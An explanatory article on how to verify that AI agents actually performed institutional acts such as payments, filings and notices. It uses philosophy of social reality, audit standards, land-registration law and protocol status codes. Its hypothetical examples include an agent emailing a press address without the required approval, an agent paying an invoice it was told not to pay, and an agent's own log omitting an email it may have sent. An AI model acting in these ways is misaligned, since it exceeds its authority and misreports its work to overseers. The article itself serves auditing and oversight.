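# Verifying AI agents' institutional actions through records, receipts and registries

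## Institutional acts, and what can be seen of an agent performing one

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by operating other software. It opens web pages, fills in forms, writes messages and sends requests to other programs. Many of the tasks people give agents are institutional acts, which exist because a rule or convention treats some behaviour as performing them. Examples include paying an invoice, filing a tax return, appointing a director and giving a tenant notice. Verifying such an act means establishing from evidence that it took place under the rules that govern it. Watching the agent is rarely enough, for reasons that philosophers described long before AI agents existed.

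Take the instruction "pay this supplier by Friday". The company that gives it is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Whoever runs the agent and controls its software and logs is the operator, which may be the same company or a vendor. Suppose an observer records everything the agent does on Thursday afternoon. The recording contains:

- the agent opening a PDF invoice and copying out an amount and an account number;
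- keystrokes and clicks on the bank's payment form or, if the agent bypasses the form, an API call (a structured request from one program to another) carrying the same two numbers;
- a reply from the bank's server with a code meaning that it handled the request without error;
- a page with the word "submitted" and a reference number;
- a message from the agent to the principal: "I have paid the supplier."

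A payment discharges a debt, but no item on this list is that discharge. The observer can infer that a debt was discharged, and will usually be right. Whether the inference is right in this case depends on facts about the bank, the account and the rules connecting them, which the recording doesn't contain.

### Brute facts, institutional facts and "counts as"

*The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange between the philosophers Barry Smith and John Searle about Searle's 1995 book of that name, starts by distinguishing brute facts, which can hold without human beings or their institutions, from institutional facts, which cannot. The existence of the planet Earth is a brute fact, and the existence of Utah is an institutional one. The distinction can also be drawn relative to a given act. *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* traces this idea to the philosopher Elizabeth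 Anscombe, for whom the fact that someone sends a piece of paper is brute relative to the fact that someone sends a bill. In the same way, the agent's API call is brute relative to the payment, even though the call itself involves many human conventions.

Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, connects the two levels with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A ball kicked into a net counts as a goal in a match, and a piece of printed paper counts as a twenty-euro note. Each acquires what Searle calls a status function, which it can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Nothing in a banknote's chemistry lets it settle a restaurant bill in the way that a knife's shape lets it cut. The status brings rights and duties, which Searle sees as the purpose of the arrangement. When the company pays, the payment changes who owes what to whom.

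The formula can also apply to its own results. In Searle's example, certain noises count as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as undertaking a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. Settling the supplier's invoice involves a similar series of steps. Keystrokes count as completing a form. A completed form, sent by a user with the right permissions, counts as an order to the bank. The bank's execution of the order counts as a transfer, and a transfer of the right sum to the right creditor counts as settling the invoice. Each step has its own context C, and the recording of Thursday afternoon covers only the first step and perhaps part of the second.

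Whether an institutional act has taken place is still a matter of fact. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, distinguishes two senses of "subjective". Money is subjective in the sense that it exists only because people have certain attitudes towards it. Yet a person who believes that the genuine twenty-dollar bill in his hand is not one is mistaken. Likewise, whether the company has paid the invoice doesn't depend on what the agent or the principal believes.

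### How identical clicks can be a payment, a void attempt or a rehearsal

The context C is the most important part of Searle's formula, but the formula doesn't specify what it includes. The fullest account of this comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, one of Searle's teachers. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) examined utterances he called performatives, which perform an act instead of describing it. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

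Agents write both sentences that perform an act and sentences that report one. "We hereby terminate the contract", in an email from the agent to a landlord, may itself be the termination. "I have terminated the contract", in the agent's message to its principal, is a report and can be false. Austin says he was told that American courts exclude ordinary hearsay but admit testimony about a performative utterance, because the witness is reporting something that a person did.

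Saying the words or pressing the buttons is seldom enough. Austin listed six conditions for an act to go smoothly, and he extended them beyond speech to all ritual or conventional acts, including placing a bet by putting a coin into a machine. If any of the first four conditions is not met, the act is not performed at all, which Austin called a misfire.

| Condition | An example from Austin | The supplier's invoice |
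|---|---|---|
| An accepted procedure with a conventional effect exists | A husband says "I divorce you" in a country that recognises no such procedure | The agent emails the supplier "we hereby pay you" |
| The persons and circumstances fit the procedure | The purser, and not the captain, conducts a wedding on board | The agent's login may prepare payments but not release them |
| The participants carry it out correctly | Someone gets the formula wrong | The account number lacks a digit and the bank rejects the order |
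| The participants carry it out completely | Someone offers a bet and nobody takes it | The bank requires a second approver, who never approves |

The remaining two conditions concern sincerity. Participants should have the thoughts or intentions that the procedure calls for, and they should behave accordingly afterwards. When these fail the act still happens, and Austin speaks of an abuse of the procedure: a person who promises with no intention of keeping his word has promised all the same. He had little patience with the idea that the real promise is an inward event of which the words are only a sign, since that idea supplies the bigamist and the welsher with an excuse. For anyone verifying an agent's acts this is a considerable relief. Whether a language model has intentions is an open question, but the answer is not needed to find out whether a bank moved money. (Austin does set aside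 duress, accident and mistake, which can make an act void or voidable on separate grounds, so the state of mind of the people involved does not drop out altogether.)

Austin adds a requirement separate from the six. To have promised, a speaker must normally have had a hearer, and the hearer must have understood the words as a promise. Philosophers now call this uptake. Austin notes that the law takes special precautions to secure it when writs and summonses are served. Uptake matters a good deal for agents that give notice or accept offers, because even a flawless letter of termination may have no effect if it is sent to a mailbox that nobody opens.

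With these conditions in hand, imagine three companies whose agents make exactly the same clicks on the same Thursday.

At one company, the agent works in the live banking system with a login authorized to release payments. The account holds enough money, the bank executes the order, and the supplier's bank credits the sum, so the agent's clicks count as a payment.

At another company, the agent's login only lets it prepare payments, so the order waits in a queue for a finance director who is on leave until the following week. The agent sees the same form and the same "submitted" page, but on Friday the supplier has not been paid.

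The operator at the last company connected the agent to the bank's test environment, a copy of the bank's system that developers use to try out software. The copy returns reference numbers in the same format as the real system but moves no money. Austin's comparison is an actor who says "I do" on stage and marries nobody. The actor knows he is on a stage, but an agent may have no way to tell that it is in a test environment. An agent can also mistake a live form for an exercise and make a real payment.

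An act that is void as one kind of act can still count as another. Austin's bigamist fails to marry but commits bigamy. If the agent copies the supplier's account number from a forged invoice, the company makes a valid transfer to a fraudster and leaves its supplier unpaid.

### The goal is conventional and the observations are physical

Someone who sets an agent's objective, whether for training, testing or ordinary work, states the goal at the conventional level, such as that the supplier is paid and the debt is gone. But they can automatically measure only physical signs, such as text on a screen, a server's reply or a sequence of clicks. These signs can appear without the goal being met, and vice versa.

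One set of observations is compatible with several institutional states, as in the three companies. The recording of the agent's session is identical at all three, so a test that uses only the recording to decide whether the debt is paid must return the same verdict for each. A verdict of "paid" is wrong about two of them, and "not paid" is wrong about the third. Recording more of the session, down to the timing of each keystroke, would not fix the test, because the cases differ in the permissions on a login, the availability of a finance director and the address of a server.

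Many different behaviours can also produce the same institutional state. The company can settle the invoice by bank transfer, card, cheque or cash, and sometimes by setting it off against money the supplier owes it. An objective written as a list of clicks would therefore reject some agents that had paid the invoice and accept some that had not.

A manager who wonders whether a clerk has paid a bill faces the same difficulty, so she checks the bank statement rather than footage of the clerk at work.

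### Records as the bridge

A bank statement is useful because it belongs to both the physical and the institutional level. It is made of ink or magnetic traces, so a person or a program can inspect it. The institution's own procedures produce it, so when things go well, its contents depend on the institutional state that the observer cares about. How far the observer can rely on it depends on how records relate to the acts they concern, and philosophers disagree about that relation.

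The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris takes the boldest position, which he calls documentality. *Constitutive Rules* (Ferraris, 2018) gives his formula for social objects as "Object = Recorded Act". A debt or a marriage results from an act that involves at least two people, "or a person and a delegated machine", and that leaves a trace on some medium, which may be paper, a disk or human memory. He holds that records are necessary for social reality and also sufficient for it, given creatures with our senses and memory. He argues partly from the weaknesses of the rival explanation, collective acceptance, which he considers a vague notion with no clear location. He says it has trouble with debts, because it is hard to find a physical object that counts as the debt, while a bookkeeper can simply enter the debt in a column. It also fails to fit inflation, in which everyone agrees that 1,000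 marks is a lot of money and the notes become worthless anyway.

Searle holds that collective acceptance creates a status and that documents, which he calls "status indicators" in *Social Ontology*, mainly indicate it. He had once written that magnetic traces on a bank's disk are a form of money. Smith objected that nobody can buy anything with a blip on a disk, and that Searle had confused a record of a thing with the thing itself. In Smith and Searle, Searle concedes that the traces represent money but are not money themselves.

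For an ordinary bank balance, the dispute has almost no practical effect. Searle holds that changes in the amount of money a person has in the bank consist entirely in changes in the bank's representation of it, so both philosophers would have an observer check the bank's ledger. They disagree about cases where a record conflicts with the rules behind it. Smith imagines a man who murders a homeowner, hides the body and alters the registration documents, so that everyone counts him as the owner although he is not. Searle replies that calling someone else the real owner appeals to preferred criteria for counting people as owners, criteria that ought to prevail over what people currently do. "Object = Recorded Act", read literally, has more difficulty with this case, because the murderer's entry in the register is as well inscribed as any other. Ferraris partly anticipates the problem by granting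 that an arbitrary recording is not valid and that each recording needs a place in a wider network of recordings.

Searle's view is the safer default for verification. An observer should treat a record as evidence of an act, open to error and forgery, unless the institution's rules make the entry itself the act, as some title registers do. A missing record calls for similar caution, because ownership can exist without one. In another of Smith's examples, a family owns a Dutch painting for ninety years before anyone issues a document saying so.

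Ferraris is nevertheless right that strangers can do little without records, and *How to Do Things with Documents* (Smith 2012) explains why. Two neighbours can rely on memory and reputation to uphold a promise, but larger societies need something that outlasts witnesses and can pass between people who will never meet. Documents meet this need because people can sign, countersign, store, register and copy them, and can link them into audit trails. Smith's list also includes forging, hiding and losing them. He adds that the system depends on agreement about who has the authority to fill in a document, validate it and determine its legal implications. The agent that typed the payment order lacks the authority that a bank's clerk has over the bank's ledger.

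### Records, receipts, attestations, registries, hashes and signatures

A record is any trace of an event that someone can consult later, such as a line in a ledger, an entry in a log file or an archived email. The party that writes and holds it is the record-keeper. A record is independent if neither the agent nor its operator controls the record-keeper. The bank's ledger is therefore independent evidence about the supplier's invoice, but the agent's activity log is not.

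A receipt is a message telling a party that something was received, decided or done. The "submitted" page is a weak receipt. Receipts range from "your file arrived" to "the money is in the account", and the wording can make the difference easy to miss. An attestation is a statement of fact signed by an identifiable party, so that others can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it since. A registry is an official or commonly relied-on register whose entries have legal or practical effect. Land and company registers are the usual examples.

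Checking digital records for alteration relies on two tools from cryptography. The first, a cryptographic hash, is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit in an invoice gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. Someone who recorded the hash of a bank statement on Thursday can therefore check on Monday whether the file she has is identical. The hash doesn't show who wrote the statement or whether it was accurate.

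A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software typically computes the hash of the message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message has not changed. The checker still has to learn from another source that the key belongs to the bank and that no thief has copied it. Even then, the signature establishes only that the bank made the statement it signed. A valid signature on "we received your order at 15:02" does not show that the supplier has been paid.

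## Deciding in advance which record would settle the question

The bank's signed message "we received your order at 15:02" would settle whether the order arrived before the afternoon cut-off. To learn whether the supplier has the money, the company needs a different record, perhaps from a different party and some days later. The company should choose which record to check before the agent acts, because a person who already has a receipt tends to settle on a test that the receipt passes. Some records also exist only if someone arranged for them. For example, a bank can't put an invoice number on a statement line if the agent left the reference field blank.

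### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

Agents and their operators usually report success in loose terms, such as "I have paid the supplier" or "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what such a statement needs before anyone can check it. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

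- the policy that the actions should meet, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the required records, which the checker must be able to obtain from named writers;
- the decision rule that leads from those records to a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the logs contain. Zhao and colleagues take the structure of their definition from auditing, specifically ISAE 3000, an international standard for engagements in which a practitioner gives a conclusion on something other than historical accounts. Under that standard, the practitioner asks at the outset whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Zhao and colleagues leave aside sampling, materiality and the auditor's independence. They want the writers named because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A legal duty to keep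 logs does not replace choosing the records in advance. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

The instruction "pay this supplier by Friday" can be specified in the same way. The policy might be version 4 of the company's payment rules, which require the account number to match both the invoice and the company's own supplier file. The action is a transfer of the invoiced sum. Writing down the period shows that "by Friday" could mean either that the bank has the order by then or that the supplier has the money. The records might be the bank's statements for every account the agent can draw on, plus a confirmation from the supplier, and the decision rule must cover cases where they disagree.

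### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

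One counterexample is enough to contradict a claim about every email in March, but supporting the claim requires an account of all of them. A claim about a single act is usually easier to support than to contradict. One authentic credit entry for the right sum is nearly enough to support "the supplier has received the money for this invoice", but contradicting it takes a record that is complete for the period and in which the payment would have to appear. Principals often need both kinds of claim. A company that asks whether its agent paid this invoice would usually also like to know that the agent paid nothing else.

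### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues work through a hypothetical case written for teaching, and they did not run an agent. In the case, a firm's agent reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The paper turns this into the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of the firm's policy P-7.

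P-7 relies on an authorization server, a program that issues permissions, called grants, to other programs. Before the agent sends an external email with an attachment, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them as a batch. The new claim is narrower than the firm's sentence because it doesn't cover emails without attachments and it allows batch approval. A customer who read the original sentence would probably not have guessed either.

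Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, and the authorization server writes another, which lists grants. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which writes the third log. It records each delivery and itself computes the attachment's hash. The case then covers five states of the evidence.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. The configuration establishes what the agent could do, but it contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot determine whether the March claim is true.

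In State B the auditor has all three logs, and their records of an email labelled tx-19 are consistent. The authorization server logged a user's approval of the grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March. Four seconds later the gateway logged delivery to the recipient named in the grant, with a matching hash. This email met P-7, but to verify the March claim the auditor must find the same match for each of the other deliveries.

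State C concerns tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under a user's account, but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim. A later section discusses why a click in a chat window carries less authority than a grant. The finding doesn't settle what the user understood or intended, or who bears legal responsibility.

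In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks a correlation identifier, the shared reference that would let an auditor match entries across logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. State D resembles State C because no surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but the verdict is undecidable because a person may have approved a grant that was recorded in the lost log. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, without reporting a violation of P-7.

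In State E, the agent's log passes every check. It is signed and hash-chained, meaning that each entry includes a hash of the one before it. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record shows who sent it, the fourth email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues also prove, under a simple model, that no log written only by the audited party can support a claim like this one. Their result concerns the problem of omitted actions.

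The gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent, even if other teams run them. Their logs are good evidence for a manager who doubts the agent or the team behind it. An outsider who doubts the firm would want a record that the firm doesn't control, such as one from the recipient's mail server. The method is also untested. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields and whole logs, and counting how often the resulting verdicts are wrong.

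### Constitutive and evidentiary records

A record is evidentiary when it reports an act done elsewhere, and such a record can be wrong. The gateway's entry for tx-23 is evidentiary because the delivery it reports did not depend on being logged. A record is constitutive when making it is the act, or a condition of the act. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) draws a related distinction between declarative power, which turns a belief into an institutional fact, and registering power, which fixes that fact in an artefact. A clerk who files a copy of a signed contract only registers what the parties have already done, while a land registrar who enters a new owner exercises both powers at once.

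What a record proves depends most on whether it is evidentiary or constitutive. If an evidentiary record is missing, the act may still have happened, so the checker has to ask how complete the records are. If a constitutive record is missing, the act has not taken effect, whatever else the parties signed. A mistaken constitutive entry can also change who has which rights, whereas a false entry in a delivery log doesn't change where the email is.

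### Registered land and the forged transfer

Land registration in England and Wales provides a hard test. Under section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002*, if the registrar enters a person as proprietor (here meaning legal owner) of a legal estate that would not otherwise belong to them, the law treats the estate as "vested in him as a result of the registration". The official *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* give the example of someone registered through a forged transfer, in whom the legal estate still vests.

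Suppose an agent at a conveyancing firm submits a transfer on which a fraudster has forged the seller's signature, and the registrar registers the innocent buyer as the owner. The buyer has legal title even though the seller never transferred anything. Section 58 has an exception for entries where another registration requirement is still unmet, so even here the checker needs to look beyond the name on the register.

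Title acquired this way may not last. Schedule 4 of the Act lets a court order an alteration of the register to correct a mistake, and lets the registrar make one without a court order. When the correction would harm a registered proprietor's title, the Act calls it rectification and limits it. A proprietor in possession of the land can normally refuse rectification. He loses that protection if he caused or substantially contributed to the mistake by fraud or lack of proper care, or if leaving the register unchanged would be unjust for some other reason. A court that has the power to rectify must use it unless the circumstances are exceptional. So a buyer who has moved in may keep a house that its owner never sold, but a forger who registers himself, like the murderer in Smith's thought experiment, has little protection.

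In the Court of Appeal's *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the forged document was a charge, which secures a mortgage, rather than a transfer. In May 2006 a fraudster used a house in Ilford as security to borrow £64,500 from a lender called Swift. The homeowner had not applied for the loan and never received the money. The registrar entered the charge on 2 June, nobody kept up the interest payments, and Swift went to court for possession of the house. Swift then accepted that the charge was forged, and in January 2009 the parties agreed to an order deleting the entry.

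Swift claimed compensation from the Land Registry. The registrar replied that Swift had lost nothing, because the homeowner was living in the house and could have had the charge removed at any time. The Court of Appeal rejected this and upheld an award of £90,658.99. Under the Act, when the register is rectified, a proprietor who claims in good faith under a forged document is treated as having suffered a loss, as if the document had been genuine. Lord Justice Patten, who gave the only full judgment, did not find the point easy and thought the Law Commission should look at it. He was firmer on the underlying principle that registration creates the proprietor's title, whatever the quality of the document that led to it. The court also declined to follow its own 2002 decision in Malory, which had left the victim of a forged transfer as the beneficial owner and given the registered buyer only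 a bare legal title.

Other people can rely on the entry while it stands. The judgment quotes an earlier ruling, under the previous Act of 1925, that a person registered through a forged transfer can sell the land and create valid mortgages over it while he remains on the register.

Whether the register shows a transfer and whether the transfer was valid are therefore separate questions that need separate records. An official copy of the register settles whether the buyer is the registered proprietor today. It is only evidence that the agent's client bought the house from its owner, and weak evidence if someone suspects forgery, so the checker needs the signed transfer and proof of who signed it. Whether a record is constitutive or evidentiary depends on the claim being checked, so it helps to write the claim down first.

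### Who has the power to produce the effect

Some effects follow only when the right person acts. Jones, Artikis and Pitt point out in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* that organisations give some people, and not others, the power to marry couples, validate wills or appoint others to roles. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised this idea in logic in 1996 under the name "institutionalised power". Their central device is a connective, A ⇒ₛ B, which can be read as "in institution s, A counts as B". It resembles Searle's formula, with the institution in place of the context. If A ⇒ₛ B holds and A occurs, then B is official in s.

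A power can then take this form:

(conditions C hold, and agent i performs procedure p) ⇒ₛ result R

For the supplier's invoice, s is the bank, and C might include enough money in the account and a login with the right to release payments. The procedure p is the release of the payment, and R is a valid payment order. The agent whose login could only prepare payments did something that looked like p, but C did not hold, so R did not follow. The subscript identifies whose rules apply and, usually, whose records to ask for. For example, an email can terminate a lease under the contract between landlord and tenant without changing anything at the Land Registry.

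*Legal Power*, a later analysis, objects that Jones and Sergot never define institutionalised power itself. It also observes that an act can have institutional consequences without exercising a power. Theft, for example, depends on the institutional concept of ownership, but nobody has a legal power to steal. The conditions C in the notation are also seldom easy to fill in. A checklist from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, largely overlaps with Austin's conditions and adds the capacity of the people affected. According to the checklist, these elements are unlikely to appear in one place in the law.

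An agent can have the power to take an action without having permission. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich note that an action may produce its normative effects even though a rule prohibits it. If a company tells its agent not to pay a disputed invoice, and the agent pays it with a login that can release payments, the bank has still executed a valid order. The bank's ledger settles whether the payment happened, but whether the agent was permitted to make it depends on the company's instructions.

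Power also differs from practical ability. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) model the two separately in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, using the simplified example of a broker who holds goods that an owner has asked him to sell. The broker's insolvency ends his power to sell, but the goods are still on his premises and nothing physically stops him. Marino and colleagues call this an "illegitimate ability", meaning that the agent can perform an action that none of its current powers covers. The opposite mismatch occurs if a creditor seizes the goods first, since the broker still has a duty to sell them but no way to do it.

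An AI agent is in the broker's position when its login still works after the company has withdrawn its authority. A successful call to the bank's server is evidence that the agent was able to act, but it is evidence that the agent had the power to act only if the bank keeps its permissions up to date. Marino and colleagues leave open whether an act without power still produces its intended effect. That depends on the institution. As the forged transfer shows, some institutions give effect to an entry even when no valid act supports it.

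### Five acts and the records that settle them

The table applies these distinctions to five common acts. It gives the usual position, but contracts, court rules and payment systems can all change when an act takes effect. The rows on companies and land follow the practice of England and Wales. The best record is sometimes unavailable. For instance, a company can't demand its supplier's bank statement, so it may have to rely on its own bank's debit entry together with a confirmation from the supplier.

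| Act | What makes it effective | Best record | Who writes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by bank transfer | The supplier's bank credits the supplier's account | The credit entry on that account | The supplier's bank | Which invoice the money settles, and whether anyone can still reverse the transfer |
| Court filing | The court office accepts the document under its filing rules | The entry in the court's case register, with the court's stamped copy | The court office | Whether the other side has received the document, and whether a judge will later strike it out |
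| Company registration | The registrar incorporates the company | The certificate of incorporation (constitutive, together with the registration) | The registrar of companies | Whether the named directors are real people who agreed to serve |
| Contractual notice | The notice arrives in the way the contract lays down, or the contract treats it as having arrived | A delivery record for the address in the contract, tied to a copy of the notice | The courier, the mail provider or the recipient | Whether the sender had authority, and whether the contract allowed this notice at all |
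| Land transfer | The registrar enters the buyer as proprietor and no other registration requirement remains | An official copy of the register (the entry is constitutive) | HM Land Registry | Whether the seller's signature was genuine, and whether a court or the registrar will alter the entry |

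## What acknowledgment, acceptance and completion each establish

The records in this table usually arrive late, and some never reach the company. In the meantime, the agent sees status messages with words like "received", "accepted", "processing" and "done". These messages are often evidence of less than the words suggest, so it helps to sort them by what they establish.

- An acknowledgment answers "did it arrive?" It shows that a message or document reached the other side, and sometimes that its format is valid.
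- Acceptance answers "did anyone take it on?" The institution or counterparty has taken on the submission, or agreed to it, under its own rules.
- Completion answers "did the effect follow?" The money is in the supplier's account, or the new owner's name is on the register.

Each signal can occur without the one after it. A mail server can receive an offer that nobody reads, and a supplier can accept an order and go out of business before shipping anything.

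What a message establishes depends on the agent's task. A report that an email has reached the landlord's mailbox signals completion if the task was to deliver the email, but only acknowledgment if the task was to agree a new rent. As in Searle's formula, the end of one step is often the start of the next, so the company has to specify what it claims the agent has done before it can classify a status.

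### Email and the 250 reply

SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass messages to each other, is a dialogue of commands and three-digit replies. The sending program names the sender and each recipient, transmits the text, and ends it with a line containing a single full stop. If all goes well, the receiving server replies with the code 250, whose standard wording is "Requested mail action okay, completed" (Klensin, 2008, *SMTP*).

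At this point, the "completed" reply establishes that responsibility for the message has passed from one server to another. The receiving server must now deliver the message if the mailbox exists, retry if there is a temporary fault, and notify the sender if it gives up. In the terms used here, the server has accepted the job of delivery. An agent could easily take "completed" to mean that the recipient has the email, but the reply doesn't establish that, or whether the recipient accepts anything in it.

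Delivery can still fail after the server replies OK. The server may have been unable to check the address during the exchange, for example because it only relays mail for another system. If the server finds that it can deliver to only some of a message's recipients, it must still reply OK and report the failures in a separate email. It sends that email to the return address supplied with the message, but must not send it if that address is blank. An agent that can send from an address but not read its inbox would see the OK reply but not the failure report.

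Servers also silently discard some mail, mostly because of spam. Klensin calls this "extremely dangerous" but concedes that it is permitted in practice. After a 250 reply, the absence of a failure notice is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of delivery. A letter of termination that the landlord's server silently drops can leave the same trace in the sender's log as one that the landlord reads.

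A "delivery" entry in a gateway log is normally based on a 250 reply from the recipient's server. In the case of the March emails, such an entry is enough to check a policy about what the agent sent, but it wouldn't prove that the outside lawyer received anything.

The number also means little without the command it answers. A server replies 250 when it accepts a recipient's address, before it has received any of the message, and it also replies 250 to NOOP, a command that does nothing. A log that records the codes without the commands is therefore nearly useless as evidence of delivery.

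SMTP has a separate reply code for one kind of uncertainty. A sender can ask a server to verify that an address exists, but many servers refuse because spammers abuse the feature. A server that refuses must reply 252, which means that it can't verify the user but will accept the message and attempt delivery. The standard forbids replying 250 after checking only the address's syntax.

Evidence of later stages has to come from other messages. *SMTP Delivery Status Notifications* (Moore, 1996) defines an extension that lets a sending program request a delivery report. The extension is optional, so the sender first has to find out whether the receiving server supports it. A positive report shows that the message reached the mailbox. A read notification comes from the recipient's mail program and shows that the program displayed the message. It doesn't show that anyone understood or agreed to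 the contents. Many programs let the recipient decline to send a read notification, so not receiving one shows very little.

### Web requests and business documents

Most of the APIs that agents call use HTTP. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines the status code 202 (Accepted) for a request that the server has taken in but not finished processing. The server may never act on the request, and may refuse it when its turn comes. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the caller has to learn the outcome some other way. The standard advises the server to link to a page where the caller can follow the request's progress. If an agent stores the 202 and never opens that page, it has evidence that the request arrived but not that it had any effect.

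Other success codes are more definite, but it is easy to read too much into them. Code 201 means the request created something new on the server, which at a bank may be a payment order that still needs a second approver. Code 204 means the server has carried out the requested action, but if the agent only asked to add an order to a queue, the order has only been queued.

Standards for business documents tend to separate the signals more explicitly. In ebXML, a family of standards from around 2000 for exchanging orders, invoices and similar documents, a company can return a receipt acknowledgment once it has received a document and can read it. It can then return an acceptance acknowledgment once the document has passed its business rules and been sent on for processing. Neither acknowledgment is a reply to the document itself, so a buyer who has both for a purchase order still needs the supplier's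 response, which may be a refusal.

Version 2 of HL7, a standard for messages between medical systems, makes a comparable distinction. When a hospital ward's software sends the laboratory an order for a blood test, a commit acknowledgment means that the laboratory's system has stored the message safely, so the ward's software doesn't need to resend it. An application acknowledgment comes later and reports whether the laboratory's software processed the order, found an error in it or rejected it. Even a positive application acknowledgment doesn't mean that anyone has drawn the patient's blood. HL7's general name for the commit acknowledgment is "accept acknowledgment", which is confusing because a system can send a positive one for an order that the laboratory's software later rejects.

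### One health claim, three messages

A US health insurance claim shows the whole sequence. Suppose a clinic's agent bills an insurer $240 for an appointment. It sends the claim and fifty others in one file, using the standard electronic format for claims, known as the 837.

The first reply is a 999, or implementation acknowledgment, which shows whether the file follows the format's rules. A file can pass even if a patient listed in it has no policy with the insurer, because the 999 covers only the file's structure, not the accuracy of its contents.

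The next record, the 277CA or claim acknowledgment, shows whether the insurer has accepted each claim for adjudication, the process of deciding what to pay. The insurer may reject a claim at this stage because it doesn't recognise the patient's membership number. If it accepts the claim, it usually assigns a claim number, which the clinic should keep as evidence that the claim exists in the insurer's system. The insurer can still decide that the policy doesn't cover the appointment.

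The 835, or remittance advice, reports the decision. For the $240 claim, it might show a payment of $180, with a code explaining that the patient owes the other $60. It might instead show a payment of zero, so an agent that treats any 835 as proof of payment would count refused claims as paid. The insurer sends the money separately, usually by bank transfer or cheque, and the clinic matches it to the 835 using a trace number that appears with both. The insurer may later recover an overpayment by deducting it from another remittance.

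The 835 is the completion signal for the insurer's decision on the claim. To confirm that it has the money, the clinic needs to see the credit in its bank account, and it can use the 835 to identify what the credit is for.

Many clinics send their claims through a clearinghouse, a company that checks them and forwards them to the insurer. The clearinghouse issues its own reports, and "accepted" in these reports may mean only that the clearinghouse took the claim, which the insurer may not have received yet.

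### What an acknowledgment proves in law

The law on electronic messages also distinguishes a message's arrival from everything that follows. The Model Law on Electronic Commerce (UNCITRAL, 1999), published by the United Nations body for international trade law, is a text for countries to adapt into their own statutes. Article 14 covers acknowledgments of receipt when the sender asked for one or the parties agreed on one. Unless they also agreed on its form, any communication or conduct that shows the message arrived is enough. For example, a supplier can acknowledge receipt of an order by sending an automated reply or shipping the goods.

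When a sender has the recipient's acknowledgment, the law presumes that the recipient received the message, but not that the content received matches what was sent. Suppose an agent orders 100 chairs, and a file conversion error changes the quantity to 1,000 in the supplier's system. The supplier's "order received" is evidence that an order arrived, but not of the quantity it contained. If the acknowledgment also states that the message met agreed technical requirements, the law presumes that too, but a well-formed order for 1,000 chairs would meet the same requirements. An acknowledgment that repeated the order, or included a hash of the file as received, would expose the discrepancy.

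Section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has enacted, reaches the same result. An electronic acknowledgment from the recipient's system establishes that the system received a record, but does not by itself establish that the content received matches the content sent. The Act also treats a record as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such records, in a form the system can process, even if no person knows it is there. Receipt in this sense requires much less than Austin's uptake, which required the hearer to understand.

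Article 14 also covers what happens when no acknowledgment arrives. If the sender has made the message conditional on an acknowledgment, the law treats the message as never sent until the acknowledgment arrives. If the sender has set no such condition, the sender must wait for the agreed time, or a reasonable time, and may then give notice that no acknowledgment has come and set a further reasonable deadline. The sender may treat the message as never sent only if that deadline also passes, and only after notifying the recipient.

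If an agent orders chairs and hears nothing back, the order may still stand, so buying them elsewhere could leave it with two sets. Making the order conditional on an acknowledgment removes that risk. A tenant's notice of termination shouldn't include the same condition, because a landlord who wanted to keep the tenant might be able to block the termination by staying silent.

Acknowledging an offer is different from accepting it. Under the Model Law, people can make and accept offers by electronic message, but Article 14 deals only with the legal consequences of a message's sending and receipt. An online shop's automatic "thank you for your order" often acknowledges the customer's offer without accepting it, and many shops' terms postpone acceptance until dispatch. A message such as "We confirm your order and will deliver on Tuesday" acknowledges the offer and also appears to accept it,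 unless the shop's terms provide otherwise.

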